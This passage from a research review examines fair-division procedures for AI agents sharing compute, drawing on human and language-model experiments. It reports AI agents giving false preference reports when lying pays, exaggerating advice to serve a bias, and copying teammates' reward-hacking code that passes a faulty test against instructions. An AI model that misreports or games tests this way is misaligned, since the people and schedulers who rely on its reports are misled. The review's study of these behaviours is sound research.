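In the second experiment, the gap between Selfridge–Conway and Dubins–Spanier shrank from 35 percentage points to 8, and the gap between Selfridge–Conway and last diminisher shrank from 20 points to 3. The change of opponents may be only part of the reason. Honest play of a proportional procedure leaves at most one of three agents envious, and the valuations in the first experiment made the subject that agent under Dubins–Spanier. When people play all three parts, the average envy rate will be lower even if they behave the same way.

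The remaining difference is statistically significant when the analysis groups results by subject (*p* = 0.043), but not when it groups them by session (*p* = 0.118). Grouping by subject accounts for the same person playing many rounds, but people in the same session also affect each other's results. Grouping by session accounts for this and so suits the experiment better, although it leaves few independent groups and can easily miss a real effect. The second experiment is therefore only weak evidence that Selfridge–Conway reduces envy when everyone can misreport.

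### What people called fair

The evidence that people *consider* envy-free procedures fairer is even weaker. It comes from a survey at the end of the first experiment, which only the earlier version of the paper analyses. Of the 131 people who answered, 82 percent called ordinary cut-and-choose fair or very fair, and 88 percent called the symmetric version so. The figures were 47 percent for last diminisher and 43 percent for Dubins–Spanier.

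This comparison mixes the type of procedure with the size of the group. Subjects had used both versions of cut-and-choose with one opponent, and the other two procedures with two or three opponents. An honest player was sure of 60 points against one opponent, but only 40 or 30 against two or three. People may have preferred getting half a cake to a third or a quarter.

In the survey, people said whether Selfridge–Conway was fairer than all the other procedures, instead of rating it on the same scale. Fifty-six percent said it was, which is not significantly different from an even split (*p* = 0.11). The software had also called it "Super Fair", while last diminisher was "Last Challenger" and Even–Paz was "Super Fast". When subjects could name the fairest procedures in their own words, 53 named cut-and-choose, 37 the symmetric version and 36 Selfridge–Conway. Even–Paz got 12 mentions, Dubins–Spanier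 11 and last diminisher 4.

The published paper leaves the survey unanalysed because of possible experimenter-demand effects, in which subjects give the answers they think the researchers want. The earlier version defends the name by arguing that organisations usually advertise a new allocation method as fair. That may be realistic, but people's opinion of the procedure then cannot be separated from their response to its name.

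Forty-eight percent of the subjects would rather have bargained directly with the other players, 29 percent preferred the procedures, and the rest had no preference. Some thought that bargaining would help whoever had the worst piece, and others wanted everyone to see what each player valued.

### When simple methods did as well or better

Other experiments give less support to sophisticated procedures. In *The Limitations of Fair Division*, Schneider and Krämer (2004) had 119 people divide a pen, a lighter and a mug, along with some money, with a fictitious partner. Some used divide-and-choose (another name for cut-and-choose). The others used one of two bidding methods, adjusted Knaster or proportional Knaster. In both, each person spreads 100 points over the objects, each object goes to the higher bidder, and the person who comes out ahead pays compensation.

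Schneider and Krämer calculated that if everyone had kept to their original bids and paid what they owed, both sides would have received at least half in 75 percent of divisions under adjusted Knaster and 68 percent under proportional Knaster. When participants saw their partner's bids and could then change their own, and those who owed compensation could refuse to pay it, the figures fell to 18 and 29 percent. They conclude that the sophisticated methods lose their advantage over divide-and-choose when people can deviate.

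Their own results support this only in part. By their measure of efficiency, adjusted Knaster did fall to the level of divide-and-choose, while proportional Knaster stayed slightly ahead. But under divide-and-choose, no division gave both sides at least half. Participants earned an average of 13.21 German marks under divide-and-choose, 20.11 under adjusted Knaster and 17.89 under proportional Knaster. This difference is weak evidence about the methods, because the percentages reported beside the payoffs imply that the total was only 25 marks under divide-and-choose and 35 under the others. As a share of the total, participants got 53, 57 and 51 percent respectively.

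The experiment also combined misreporting, in which participants changed their bids after seeing their partner's, with refusal to pay compensation. Two thirds of those who owed compensation under adjusted Knaster refused to pay, so part of the collapse would not occur in a system that makes these payments automatically.

In *The Simpler, the Better*, Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin (2011) used objects that people wanted. Thirty-nine pairs of students divided six $10 gift certificates from shops they had picked themselves. They first rated all 64 possible divisions for fairness and satisfaction, then tried seven procedures and rated each result. Strict alternation, in which two people take turns choosing, produced the results rated fairest on average, even though it guarantees neither proportionality nor envy-freeness. The four most sophisticated procedures, which are all designed to produce envy-free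 and efficient results, received lower ratings.

Using any of the procedures made people more satisfied with the result. Two of the sophisticated procedures also made their results seem fairer than the same divisions had seemed beforehand. These gains didn't make up for the shortcomings of the results themselves.

The best predictor of perceived fairness was whether each person got the same number of certificates. Whether the division was envy-free made no detectable difference, and efficient divisions seemed less fair. But all the certificates had the same face value, so three certificates each also meant $30 each. That makes an equal count a natural standard, but it would be less natural for machine hours that are useful at some times and useless at others. Divide-and-choose, which is envy-free, was among the simple methods that did well, so the results don't show that people dislike envy-free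 procedures as such.

### Envy or inequality?

In everyday language, people are envious when somebody else is better off, which is different from preferring that person's share. *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2007) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two. In it, 204 people received different valuations for the same objects and bargained in pairs or groups of three by exchanging proposals and messages.

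In one example, three people share three objects and five units of money:

| | Object A | Object B | Object C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose each person gets the object on the diagonal and person 2 gets the money. All three then have 45, but person 3 would rather have object A, which they value at 50. If person 3 gets the money instead, nobody envies anybody, but the payoffs are 45, 40 and 50, so the group has to choose between equality and freedom from envy.

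People mostly chose equality. About 70 percent of agreements, both in pairs and in groups of three, had the smallest possible difference in payoffs, while only 51 percent in pairs and 31 percent in groups of three were envy-free. Envy still had a small effect. In one set of problems for pairs, the most equal of the efficient divisions was also envy-free, and 66 of 70 pairs chose it. In a matching set, the most equal division left one person envious, and 62 of 70 chose it (*p* = 0.0423). Herreiner and Puppe conclude that people use envy-freeness as a secondary criterion when equality and efficiency don't determine the choice.

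This may also explain why some subjects praised Selfridge–Conway. One of them called "the one with the two sliders" the fairest because everyone had received the same amount. Selfridge–Conway was the only procedure with two sliders, and an honest cut produced three pieces worth 40 points each to the subject. Subjects who praised the procedure may have been responding to three equal numbers on the screen rather than to its envy-freeness.

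Envy-freeness also allows divisions that people find unfair. *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of three housemates who share a rent of $3. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. If the first housemate pays the whole rent and the others live for free, nobody envies anybody, because the free rooms are worthless to the first. Charging each housemate $1 is also envy-free and seems much fairer.

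Gal and colleagues tested this on people who had used Spliddit, a website that calculates fair divisions, to share rent. Each person compared two envy-free solutions for their own home, with the other tenants' valuations slightly changed to protect their privacy. One solution was chosen arbitrarily, while the other made the worst-off tenant as well off as possible. People rated the second as significantly fairer, both to themselves and to the others. The study shows that people care about how the gains are distributed even when no one envies anyone else, but it doesn't show how much they care about envy-freeness itself, since both solutions were envy-free.

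What people know about others' shares may also matter. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025), Hosseini and colleagues compared two ways of relaxing fairness standards when exact fairness can't be achieved: withholding information about what others received, and relying on a hypothetical change to the division. People were generally more satisfied when information was withheld. In the first cake-cutting experiment, by contrast, the software showed subjects after every round what the other pieces would have been worth to them.

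## Do AI agents misreport when it pays?

People who divided cakes in the laboratory misreported in at least 40 percent of cases and often ended up worse off for it. In experiments from 2026, AI agents built on language models mostly reported honestly when lying couldn't help them, but many lied when it could. None of these experiments used cut-and-choose or Selfridge–Conway. The agents ranked schools, bid in auctions, negotiated, gave advice or shared servers, so the results apply to cake-cutting only to the extent that the incentives are similar.

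### Honest under one rule, dishonest under another

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had five agents compete for five places with employers, high schools or nurseries. Each agent saw its true preferences in its prompt but could submit a different ranking. A fixed rule then assigned the places. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash and knew everyone's preferences, which made lies that would get them a better place as easy to find as possible. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran every combination of rule, model, setting and preferences 100 times.

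Three of the five rules are strategy-proof for the agents that submit rankings. Random serial dictatorship goes through the agents in a random order and gives each one the best remaining place on its list. Under deferred acceptance, each agent applies to its first choice, and each institution provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority. Rejected agents apply to their next choice, where they can displace someone with a lower priority. Under top trading cycles, agents in effect swap the places where they have the highest priority.

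The Boston rule, traditionally used by Boston's public schools, makes every acceptance final immediately. Suppose agents A, B and C each need one of three machines. A and B like machine 1 best, and A has priority there. Machine 2 is B's second choice and C's first, and B has priority over C. If B reports honestly, it loses machine 1 to A, and C has already taken machine 2, so B gets machine 3. If B pretends to like machine 2 best, it gets machine 2 and C gets machine 3. Under deferred acceptance, B would get machine 2 without lying, because it could still displace C after losing machine 1.

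The fifth rule, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), removes claims that block other applicants without helping the agent that holds them. It can give applicants better places than deferred acceptance, but a false ranking sometimes pays. The table shows how often rankings were truthful:

| Rule | Strategy-proof? | AI agents | People in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
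| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles | yes | typically 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| EADA | no | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | no | lowest of the five | widespread misreporting |

The AI figures for deferred acceptance and EADA are averages for the two sets of preferences where an agent could gain by lying under EADA. People were more honest under EADA, although only deferred acceptance makes honesty the best choice. The AI agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, which suggests that they respond to incentives that people overlook. However, the paper's appendix prints the same instructions for both rules, including EADA's extra stage. If the agents did receive the same instructions, the gap between 95 and 87 percent must have another cause.

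Incentives don't fully explain the misreporting. Gemini misreported more often under top trading cycles, where it had nothing to gain by doing so, than under EADA. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the market was about jobs than when it was about schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was the same.

Hoshino and colleagues also ran an analysis, not planned in advance, of whether misreporting helped the agents that did it. Under the Boston rule, these agents often got places they liked better than the ones they would have got if every agent had been honest. Under EADA, they often did worse than if every agent had been honest. This comparison can't isolate the effect of one agent's lie, because other agents' lies may also have changed its place. A direct test would change one agent's report and keep all the others the same.

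### Errors that help nobody

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) report a seemingly conflicting result in *Engineering Simplicity*, where all four models misreported under deferred acceptance. They chose GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because these models could follow the task but still made mistakes. Four agents ranked four schools. Each agent received its own preferences and priorities and a general popularity ranking, but not the other agents' preferences.

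On average, the models put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. The rate was 1 percent for GPT-4o and 7.6 percent for Gemini. Four schools form six pairs, so 4.2 percent means about one reversed pair for every four rankings. The share of fully truthful rankings could therefore be anywhere from 75 percent, if each false ranking had just one reversed pair, to 96 percent, if each was completely upside down. The 95 percent that Hoshino and colleagues found lies within this range, so the results don't contradict each other. Hoshino and colleagues also used newer models, and Zhu and colleagues note that models already close to truthful play have little room to improve.

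Adding a short note to the explanation that a rejection only sends the application on to the next choice cut the average error from 4.2 to 0.2 percent. Laying out the possible outcomes as a tree cut it to 1.7 percent. Prompts to plan through the rounds or to think about the other agents' beliefs made play worse overall. Since lying could not have helped the agents, and a clearer explanation almost eliminated the false rankings, the agents seem to have been confused.

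Zhu and colleagues also replaced the full ranking with a series of questions, such as whether a certain school was the agent's favourite among those left. This is closer to how Selfridge–Conway works, because some answers take effect immediately. GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors, Gemma made 3 in 210 answers and Claude made 16 in 194, or 8 percent. These rates aren't comparable with the errors in full rankings. Claude's errors show that an agent with no reason to lie can still answer a simple question falsely, even with its own preference order in front of it.

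The same four models bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always the best strategy under this rule. All four underbid, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30 for items worth up to $49. The most common plan they wrote down was to bid slightly below their value to keep a profit, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bid. When the price instead rose step by step and each agent decided whether to stay in, the average shortfall was at most $1.20.

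Telling agents in a note that a bid decides whether they win, but not what they pay, cut their average bidding error from $3.20 to $1.95. None of the 600 plans they wrote with that note mentioned this rule, so a scheduler could not have detected the improvement from the agents' explanations.

### Exact bids and even splits

Models can also differ sharply under the same rules. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a similar auction with three bidders who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. When Llama 4 Scout had the highest value, it bid 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. It still won every time, and a winner's own bid doesn't affect the price, so its misreports didn't affect the outcome. At first, the software took the first number in each of Scout's answers as its bid, which made Scout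 seem less truthful than it was.

The experiment closest to cake-cutting was a negotiation over two divisible goods, A and B. In the basic version, there were 100 units of each. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite preferences. If each agent gets its preferred good, the total is 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. In free negotiations that ended in a deal, Llama 3.1 agents averaged 75 percent and Scout agents 76 percent. A formal protocol for offers raised Scout's average to about 83 percent but Llama 3.1's to no more than 78. The prompts told agents not to reveal their valuations, which makes good trades harder to find.

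Honest cut-and-choose would have done better in the basic version. If the two goods lie end to end and the first agent cuts, it separates 75 units of A from the rest, which makes each piece worth 150 points to it. The other agent takes the larger piece, which it values at 225 points. The total is 375, or 94 percent of the maximum, and neither agent has to state its valuation. The agents would still have to cut and choose correctly, which Albayaydh and Zhao didn't test.

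They also asked three agents to divide five indivisible tasks, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. To succeed, all three had to agree on exactly the same division within six rounds, which may have been too hard for a small model. The researchers kept no transcripts of these trials, so we can learn little from the failures about how AI agents approach fair division.

### Adding one's bias to the truth

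*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a direct conflict of interest. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the adviser wants the receiver to pick one that is higher than the true number by a fixed amount.

Economic theory predicts that this conflict prevents exact communication. If the receiver believed every number, the adviser would always exaggerate, and a receiver who expected this would stop believing exact numbers. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only the range that contains the true value. It can distinguish at most seven ranges with a bias of 0.01, and only two, below and above 0.26, with a bias of 0.12.

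The researchers tested eight models and logged 39,569 messages. The models reported the exact number when they had no bias, and typically reported the true number plus the bias when they had one. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of messages were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff or stressing honesty made hardly any difference.

Four of the models are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When the prompt gave the number of ranges, these models named a correct range in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four did so in at most 0.5 percent. Without this hint, none of the reasoning models used ranges. When the prompt gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly named the correct ones instead, in 9 to 35 percent of messages. The other reasoning models may be able to work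 out the boundaries only after being told how many ranges to use.

This isn't evidence that the models stay honest when lying would benefit them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues assume a receiver that has learned how the adviser exaggerates and subtracts the bias. With such a receiver, the two-range message would have left the adviser with a loss more than three times as large as its transparent exaggeration did. They conclude that their results don't show what these models would do where vagueness would benefit them.

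The models' exaggeration was harmless in this experiment only because the receiver could correct for it. A cake-cutting procedure, however, treats reports as true, and a receiver that did the same would have picked exactly the number the adviser wanted. If an agent exaggerated its preference for the evening in the same way, the scheduler couldn't correct for it without knowing the size of the exaggeration.

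### Strategy, confusion or instructions

An agent may misreport because it expects to gain, because it misunderstands the rule, or because its owner told it to. All three can produce the same false cut, but they need different remedies. A strategy-proof rule removes the motive for strategic lies, and clearer explanations reduce confusion. Neither stops an agent from lying on the instructions of an owner who wrongly believes that lying will help.

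An experiment can detect strategy by comparing rules under which lies pay with rules under which they don't. It can detect confusion by looking for lies that cannot pay, or by improving the explanation. To detect the effect of an owner's instructions, it has to vary them. The experiments differ in which of these they do:

| Experiment | Strategy | Confusion | Owner's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
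| Hoshino and colleagues, matching | yes, by comparing rules | yes, under strategy-proof rules | no |
| Zhu and colleagues, matching and auctions | no, since lies can't pay | yes | partly, through assigned personalities |
| Albayaydh and Zhao, auction | no, since lies can't pay | yes | no |
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues, advice | partly | yes, through test questions | partly, by stressing payoff or honesty |

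Confusion doesn't seem to explain why the reasoning models ignored the strategic message. They correctly named both sides' ideal outcomes in 91 percent of test questions, compared with 65 percent for the other models.

None of the experiments had an owner order an agent to lie. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who told some bidders to be risk-averse. This raised their average error from $3.20 to $4.71, so an instruction can distort reports without being an order to lie.

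In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the agent's true preferences into its prompt and compared its reports with them. But an owner can write false preferences into the prompt, and an agent that repeated them accurately would pass these tests while misreporting what its owner wants.

### When agents make the same choice

Agents that share a machine may run on the same model, and can then make the same mistakes at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated two servers. In the key test, nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. A status report still listed A as unavailable, but the agents also saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

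With this record, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all requests to A. They completed about six jobs and left B almost idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most requests to B and completed 4.9 jobs on average. The agents hadn't misreported anything. Crowding onto A didn't serve their own interests either, because when the other eight all choose A, an agent has a two-thirds chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B.

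Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the averages for Sol and Gemini to about 7.4 jobs. Giving all the agents the same number helped Gemini much less and made Sol's results worse. Luna and Haiku kept choosing A almost unanimously even when each agent had its own number. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that agents with identical inputs respond with the same probabilities, so giving them all accurate information doesn't ensure they spread out.

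Selfridge–Conway avoids this kind of crowding because agents choose one after another, and no two can take the same piece. But shared habits can undermine a procedure that works well only if most agents are honest. In the earlier example with two machine types, if P and Q lie independently, the Nash rule beats equal shares on average as long as each lies less than about 64 percent of the time. If they run on the same model and each lies exactly when the other does, the limit falls to 50 percent.

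### When cheating spreads

Agents may also lie more or less often once they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. Agents could submit honest code or report the fault, but the instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the test.

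Four percent of agents cheated when their team's record contained only honest work, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with no labels on anyone's work, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

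Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the earlier cheat had been accepted, and 82 percent cheated if it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

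In the Nash rule example, P and Q would average 8.9 points if each lied independently 4 percent of the time, but only 1.8 if each did so 94 percent of the time. Equal shares would give them 5. Testing each agent on its own could therefore make the Nash rule look safe when it isn't.

Lying about valuations might spread less easily than cheating on a faulty test. Vaid's agents couldn't pass the test without cheating, while Selfridge–Conway guarantees an honest agent a share it values at a third or more of the total. A false cut is also harder for other agents to recognise than a forbidden piece of code, unless the liar shares its method. But a scheduler has to accept every cut that follows the rules, and Vaid's agents were most likely to copy a cheat that had been accepted.

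Even if lying did spread, the Selfridge–Conway guarantee would still protect any agent that stayed honest.

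## Do language models judge envy-free outcomes to be fair?

Most language models accept an envy-free share nearly every time researchers ask, and most are less willing than people to accept a share that isn't envy-free. The Selfridge–Conway procedure guarantees an honest agent an envy-free share, so these models seem to value what it provides, whereas people in laboratory experiments often preferred equality. It is less clear why people sharing a computer should care what a model considers fair.

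### How models judge their own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 150 people from an earlier study. Each respondent played one of four pirates sharing ten items and saw what the items were worth to them. Some had to say whether their share was acceptable. Others could keep their share or swap it for another pirate's, and the researchers counted keeping it as judging it fair. Each model answered the same ten questions as each person, giving 1,500 answers per model.

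The table shows how often respondents judged a share fair, depending on the standard that the division met:

| Respondent | Envy-free | Proportional | Envy-free up to one item | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 4% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 5% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94–95% | 53% | 12% | 10–11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 15% | 7% |
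| Phi-4 (14B) | 97% | 64% | 22% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 34% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 74% | 41% | 20% | 12% |

The last two columns cover weaker standards for items that can't be split. In the "up to one item" cases, the respondent envied another pirate, but removing one particular item from that pirate's share would have ended the envy. In the maximin share cases, the respondent's share was worth less than a quarter of the total, but at least as much as the respondent could have secured by dividing the items into four lots and getting the worst one.

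The swap question explains part of the gap between people and models in the first column. Han and colleagues estimate that when the other pirates' valuations were hidden and people were asked whether an envy-free share was acceptable, a typical person said yes 94 percent of the time. The six older models said yes 95 to 100 percent of the time. When people saw the others' valuations and could swap, they kept an envy-free share only about 70 percent of the time, although no swap could have benefited them. Some may have swapped out of generosity, since people swapped in 17 percent of the cases where doing so would have helped another pirate at their own expense. GPT-5.6-Terra never did in such cases.

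Models differ from people mainly in rejecting the weaker standards of fairness. When asked the same question about whether shares were acceptable, without seeing the others' valuations, people accepted about 64 percent of shares that were envy-free up to one item, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 8 percent.

Some models were less likely to accept proportional shares once they could see what the others had received. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every proportional share when it saw only its own, but only about 57 percent when it saw all four. An agent is in the same position if Dubins–Spanier gives it a proportional third and it sees that another agent received a share it prefers.

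### How the question changes the standard

People called their share acceptable 73 percent of the time but kept it only 31 percent of the time when offered a swap. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. The wording also affected which standard the models applied. Han and colleagues had another model read the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 and label the main criterion in each answer. When the division was not one of the envy-free ones, the usual criterion depended on the question and on what the model could see:

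| What the model saw | Question | Usual criterion | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own share | Is it acceptable? | Proportionality | 75–100% |
| All shares, by its own valuation | Is it acceptable? | Proportionality | 28–47% |
| All shares, with the others' valuations too | Is it acceptable? | Envy-freeness | 56–95% |
| All shares | Keep or swap? | Its own payoff | 65–97% |

A model that keeps its share because no other share is worth more to it may not be judging whether the division is fair. But when the division was envy-free, the models' reasoning usually referred to envy-freeness, whichever question the researchers asked.

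An owner's instructions can also change which shares a model accepts. Gemini 2.5 Pro normally accepted every proportional share (one worth at least half the total), but only 37 percent of them when the prompt described it as a generous person. Phi-4 accepted every proportional share until the prompt called it selfish, and then it accepted only 3 percent. An agent's opinion of a division may therefore reflect its prompt more than the division.

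### Producing a fair division

Earlier experiments gave models a different job, which was to divide items among other people. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had used in a questionnaire. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. An answer could meet several standards at once:

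| Respondent | Envy-free | As equal as possible | Highest total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 31% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 9% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39% | 8% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 26% | 7% | 36% |

The models often produced envy-free divisions, but only Claude did so more often than people. They differed more from people in how rarely they chose equality. One of the problems shows what was at stake:

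| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

If person 1 gets item 4, person 2 gets items 1 and 2, and person 3 gets item 3, each has exactly 45 points. A third of the human respondents chose this division, even though everyone gets more if person 1 gets item 1, person 2 gets items 2 and 3, and person 3 gets item 4. That division yields 48, 60 and 52 points, with no envy. Claude returned it 57 times in 100 and GPT-4o 43 times. Llama usually gave item 3 to person 3 instead, which raises the total by five points but cuts person 2 from 60 points to 20.

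GPT-4o proposed the equal division once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. But when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a list of four divisions for the same problem, GPT-4o and Claude picked the equal division more than 80 percent of the time, even though the list included the division that was better for everybody. Gemini and Llama hardly ever chose it.

The difference probably has to do with how the models divided the items. Their explanations describe handing out items one by one to whoever valued them highly, which rarely produces equal totals. A model's divisions may therefore reflect its method more than its idea of fairness.

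Hosseini and Khanna asked four models for the "most desirable" division, or simply for "an allocation", without telling them to be fair. In each of the three problems where only one division had the highest total value, all four models most often returned that division.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found the same tendency even when they did ask the models to be fair. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 items. The models achieved 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total value. But on average, the most envious person valued their own share at only 8 to 15 percent of the one they envied. The Nash rule raised that figure to 67 percent and still achieved 86 percent of the highest total. Describing the task as assigning machines to teams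 made little difference.

Two features of this experiment made envy more likely. The models had to return only the final assignment, without reasoning. Some people's values also added up to more than twice as much as others', so maximising total value meant favouring them. Cake-cutting prevents this by making every agent's values add up to the same total. The models produced fairer divisions on real problems from Spliddit, where everybody's values add up to 1,000, but equal totals can't fully explain this, because the models did worse on random problems that also had equal totals.

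The models in both experiments date from 2024. The newer ones in *Fair Like Us?* judged divisions but didn't produce any, so we can't tell from the two sets of results whether models have changed. Among the newer models, GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gave similar judgments, accepting nearly all envy-free shares and about half of the proportional ones. Judging is more relevant than dividing when agents share a machine, because the scheduler can use a procedure such as Selfridge–Conway to divide the compute.

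### Whose verdict counts?

People's judgements of fairness matter partly because they affect behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject low offers, giving up money rather than accepting an unfair split. In a person, calling a division fair, abiding by it and accepting the result tend to go together, but an AI agent may call a division fair and then not abide by it, or its owner may reject the result.

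Researchers have measured the first directly, but there is much less evidence on the second. According to Albayaydh and Zhao, several studies found that language models also reject low offers in the ultimatum game unless the prompt tells them to act purely as rational maximisers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used prompts meant to induce an emotion before offering models less than half of a sum. Most models rejected more offers after prompts for sadness or disgust than after neutral ones.

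Turning down an offer is different from breaking an agreement, and none of these experiments tested whether agents keep agreements. An agent given the machine until 11:45 p.m., for example, would have to stop then even with a job unfinished. A scheduler can also stop the job, so an agent's willingness to stop matters mainly where the agent could get around the limit.

The owner's acceptance matters more, because the owner is the one harmed by a poor share and can withdraw from the arrangement. The closest evidence on what people expect is in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026). In two preregistered experiments, 2,658 people in Britain and the United States rated how socially appropriate various decisions were, and could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating.

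In the first experiment, someone split £10 with another person or left the decision to a language model. People rated an equal split highest in both cases, but they rated eight of the eleven possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model chose them. In the second experiment, an ultimatum game, people found it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than from a person. The difference was clearest for offers of more than half. They didn't find it less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on its owner's behalf.

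These ratings suggest that an owner might object to a division partly because an AI agent arranged it. But the participants judged what most people would find appropriate, and they had no agents or shares of their own.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the owners did have something at stake. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who couldn't intervene once trading began. In two of the four parallel markets, the researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

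People gave the deals almost identical fairness ratings, averaging 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. The scale ran from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, so opposite complaints could cancel out in the averages. The rankings are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the trades Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not notice their disadvantage, although the participants were volunteers from its staff. An owner's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the agent got a good share.

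A scheduler shouldn't rely on the agents' satisfaction either. If it improved an agent's share after every complaint, agents would have a reason to complain falsely, as A did in the first example of a profitable lie.

### Ruling out a request to swap

Envy-freeness is useful even if no agent feels envy and no owner thinks about fairness. In an envy-free division, no agent values another's share more than its own, so none can justify a request to swap on those grounds. In the repaired division of the first night, for example, A would gain nothing by swapping with B. An owner that knows its agent's true valuation and can see who got which hours can check whether its agent would gain from a swap, without knowing what the hours were worth to anyone else.

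Equality is harder to defend in this way, because giving three agents 45 points each is equal only if a point means the same to all of them. Hosseini and Khanna note that envy-freeness doesn't need a common scale, because each party compares the shares by its own preferences. Even if owners prefer equality, as many people do in experiments, a scheduler can't establish equality from valuations it has scaled to the same total.

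Envy-freeness addresses only requests to exchange whole shares. Two agents may still want to trade an hour each, and an owner may still argue that its job is more urgent than the others. An agent that misreported may also truly prefer another's share, but to justify a swap it would have to contradict its earlier answers. For instance, a cutter that made uneven pieces and got the smallest would have to admit that it had never valued them equally.

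## Can the no-envy guarantee reach more than three agents?

Envy-free procedures exist for any number of agents, but until 2026 the general ones needed far too many queries to be usable. Selfridge–Conway doesn't extend beyond three agents because its second stage works only if all the trimmings come from one piece.

### Why Selfridge–Conway stops at three

The second stage relies on domination. One agent dominates another if it values its own share above the other's by at least as much as it values everything still undivided. In the earlier example, where B trimmed off the first hour, A dominates B, so B can pick first from the trimmings.

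C dominates B too, since C's lead over B is 6 points and it values the trimmings at 6 points. The scheduler could so give B the whole first hour. A, B and C would then have 20, 30 and 24 points, for a total of 74 instead of 71. Each would have one unbroken four-hour share, and no agent would envy another. Selfridge–Conway doesn't check for this and splits the hour three ways.

With four agents, more than one piece may need trimming. Suppose A values every hour at 5 points, while B, C and D value the first six hours at 6 points each and the last six at 4. A cuts the night into four three-hour blocks. Each is worth 15 points to A, but the others value them at 18, 18, 12 and 12. Three agents want the two early blocks, so each early block has to lose an hour to make it worth the same to them as a late one. B then gets hours 1–3, C gets 4–6, D gets 6–9 and A gets 9–12, and no agent envies another.

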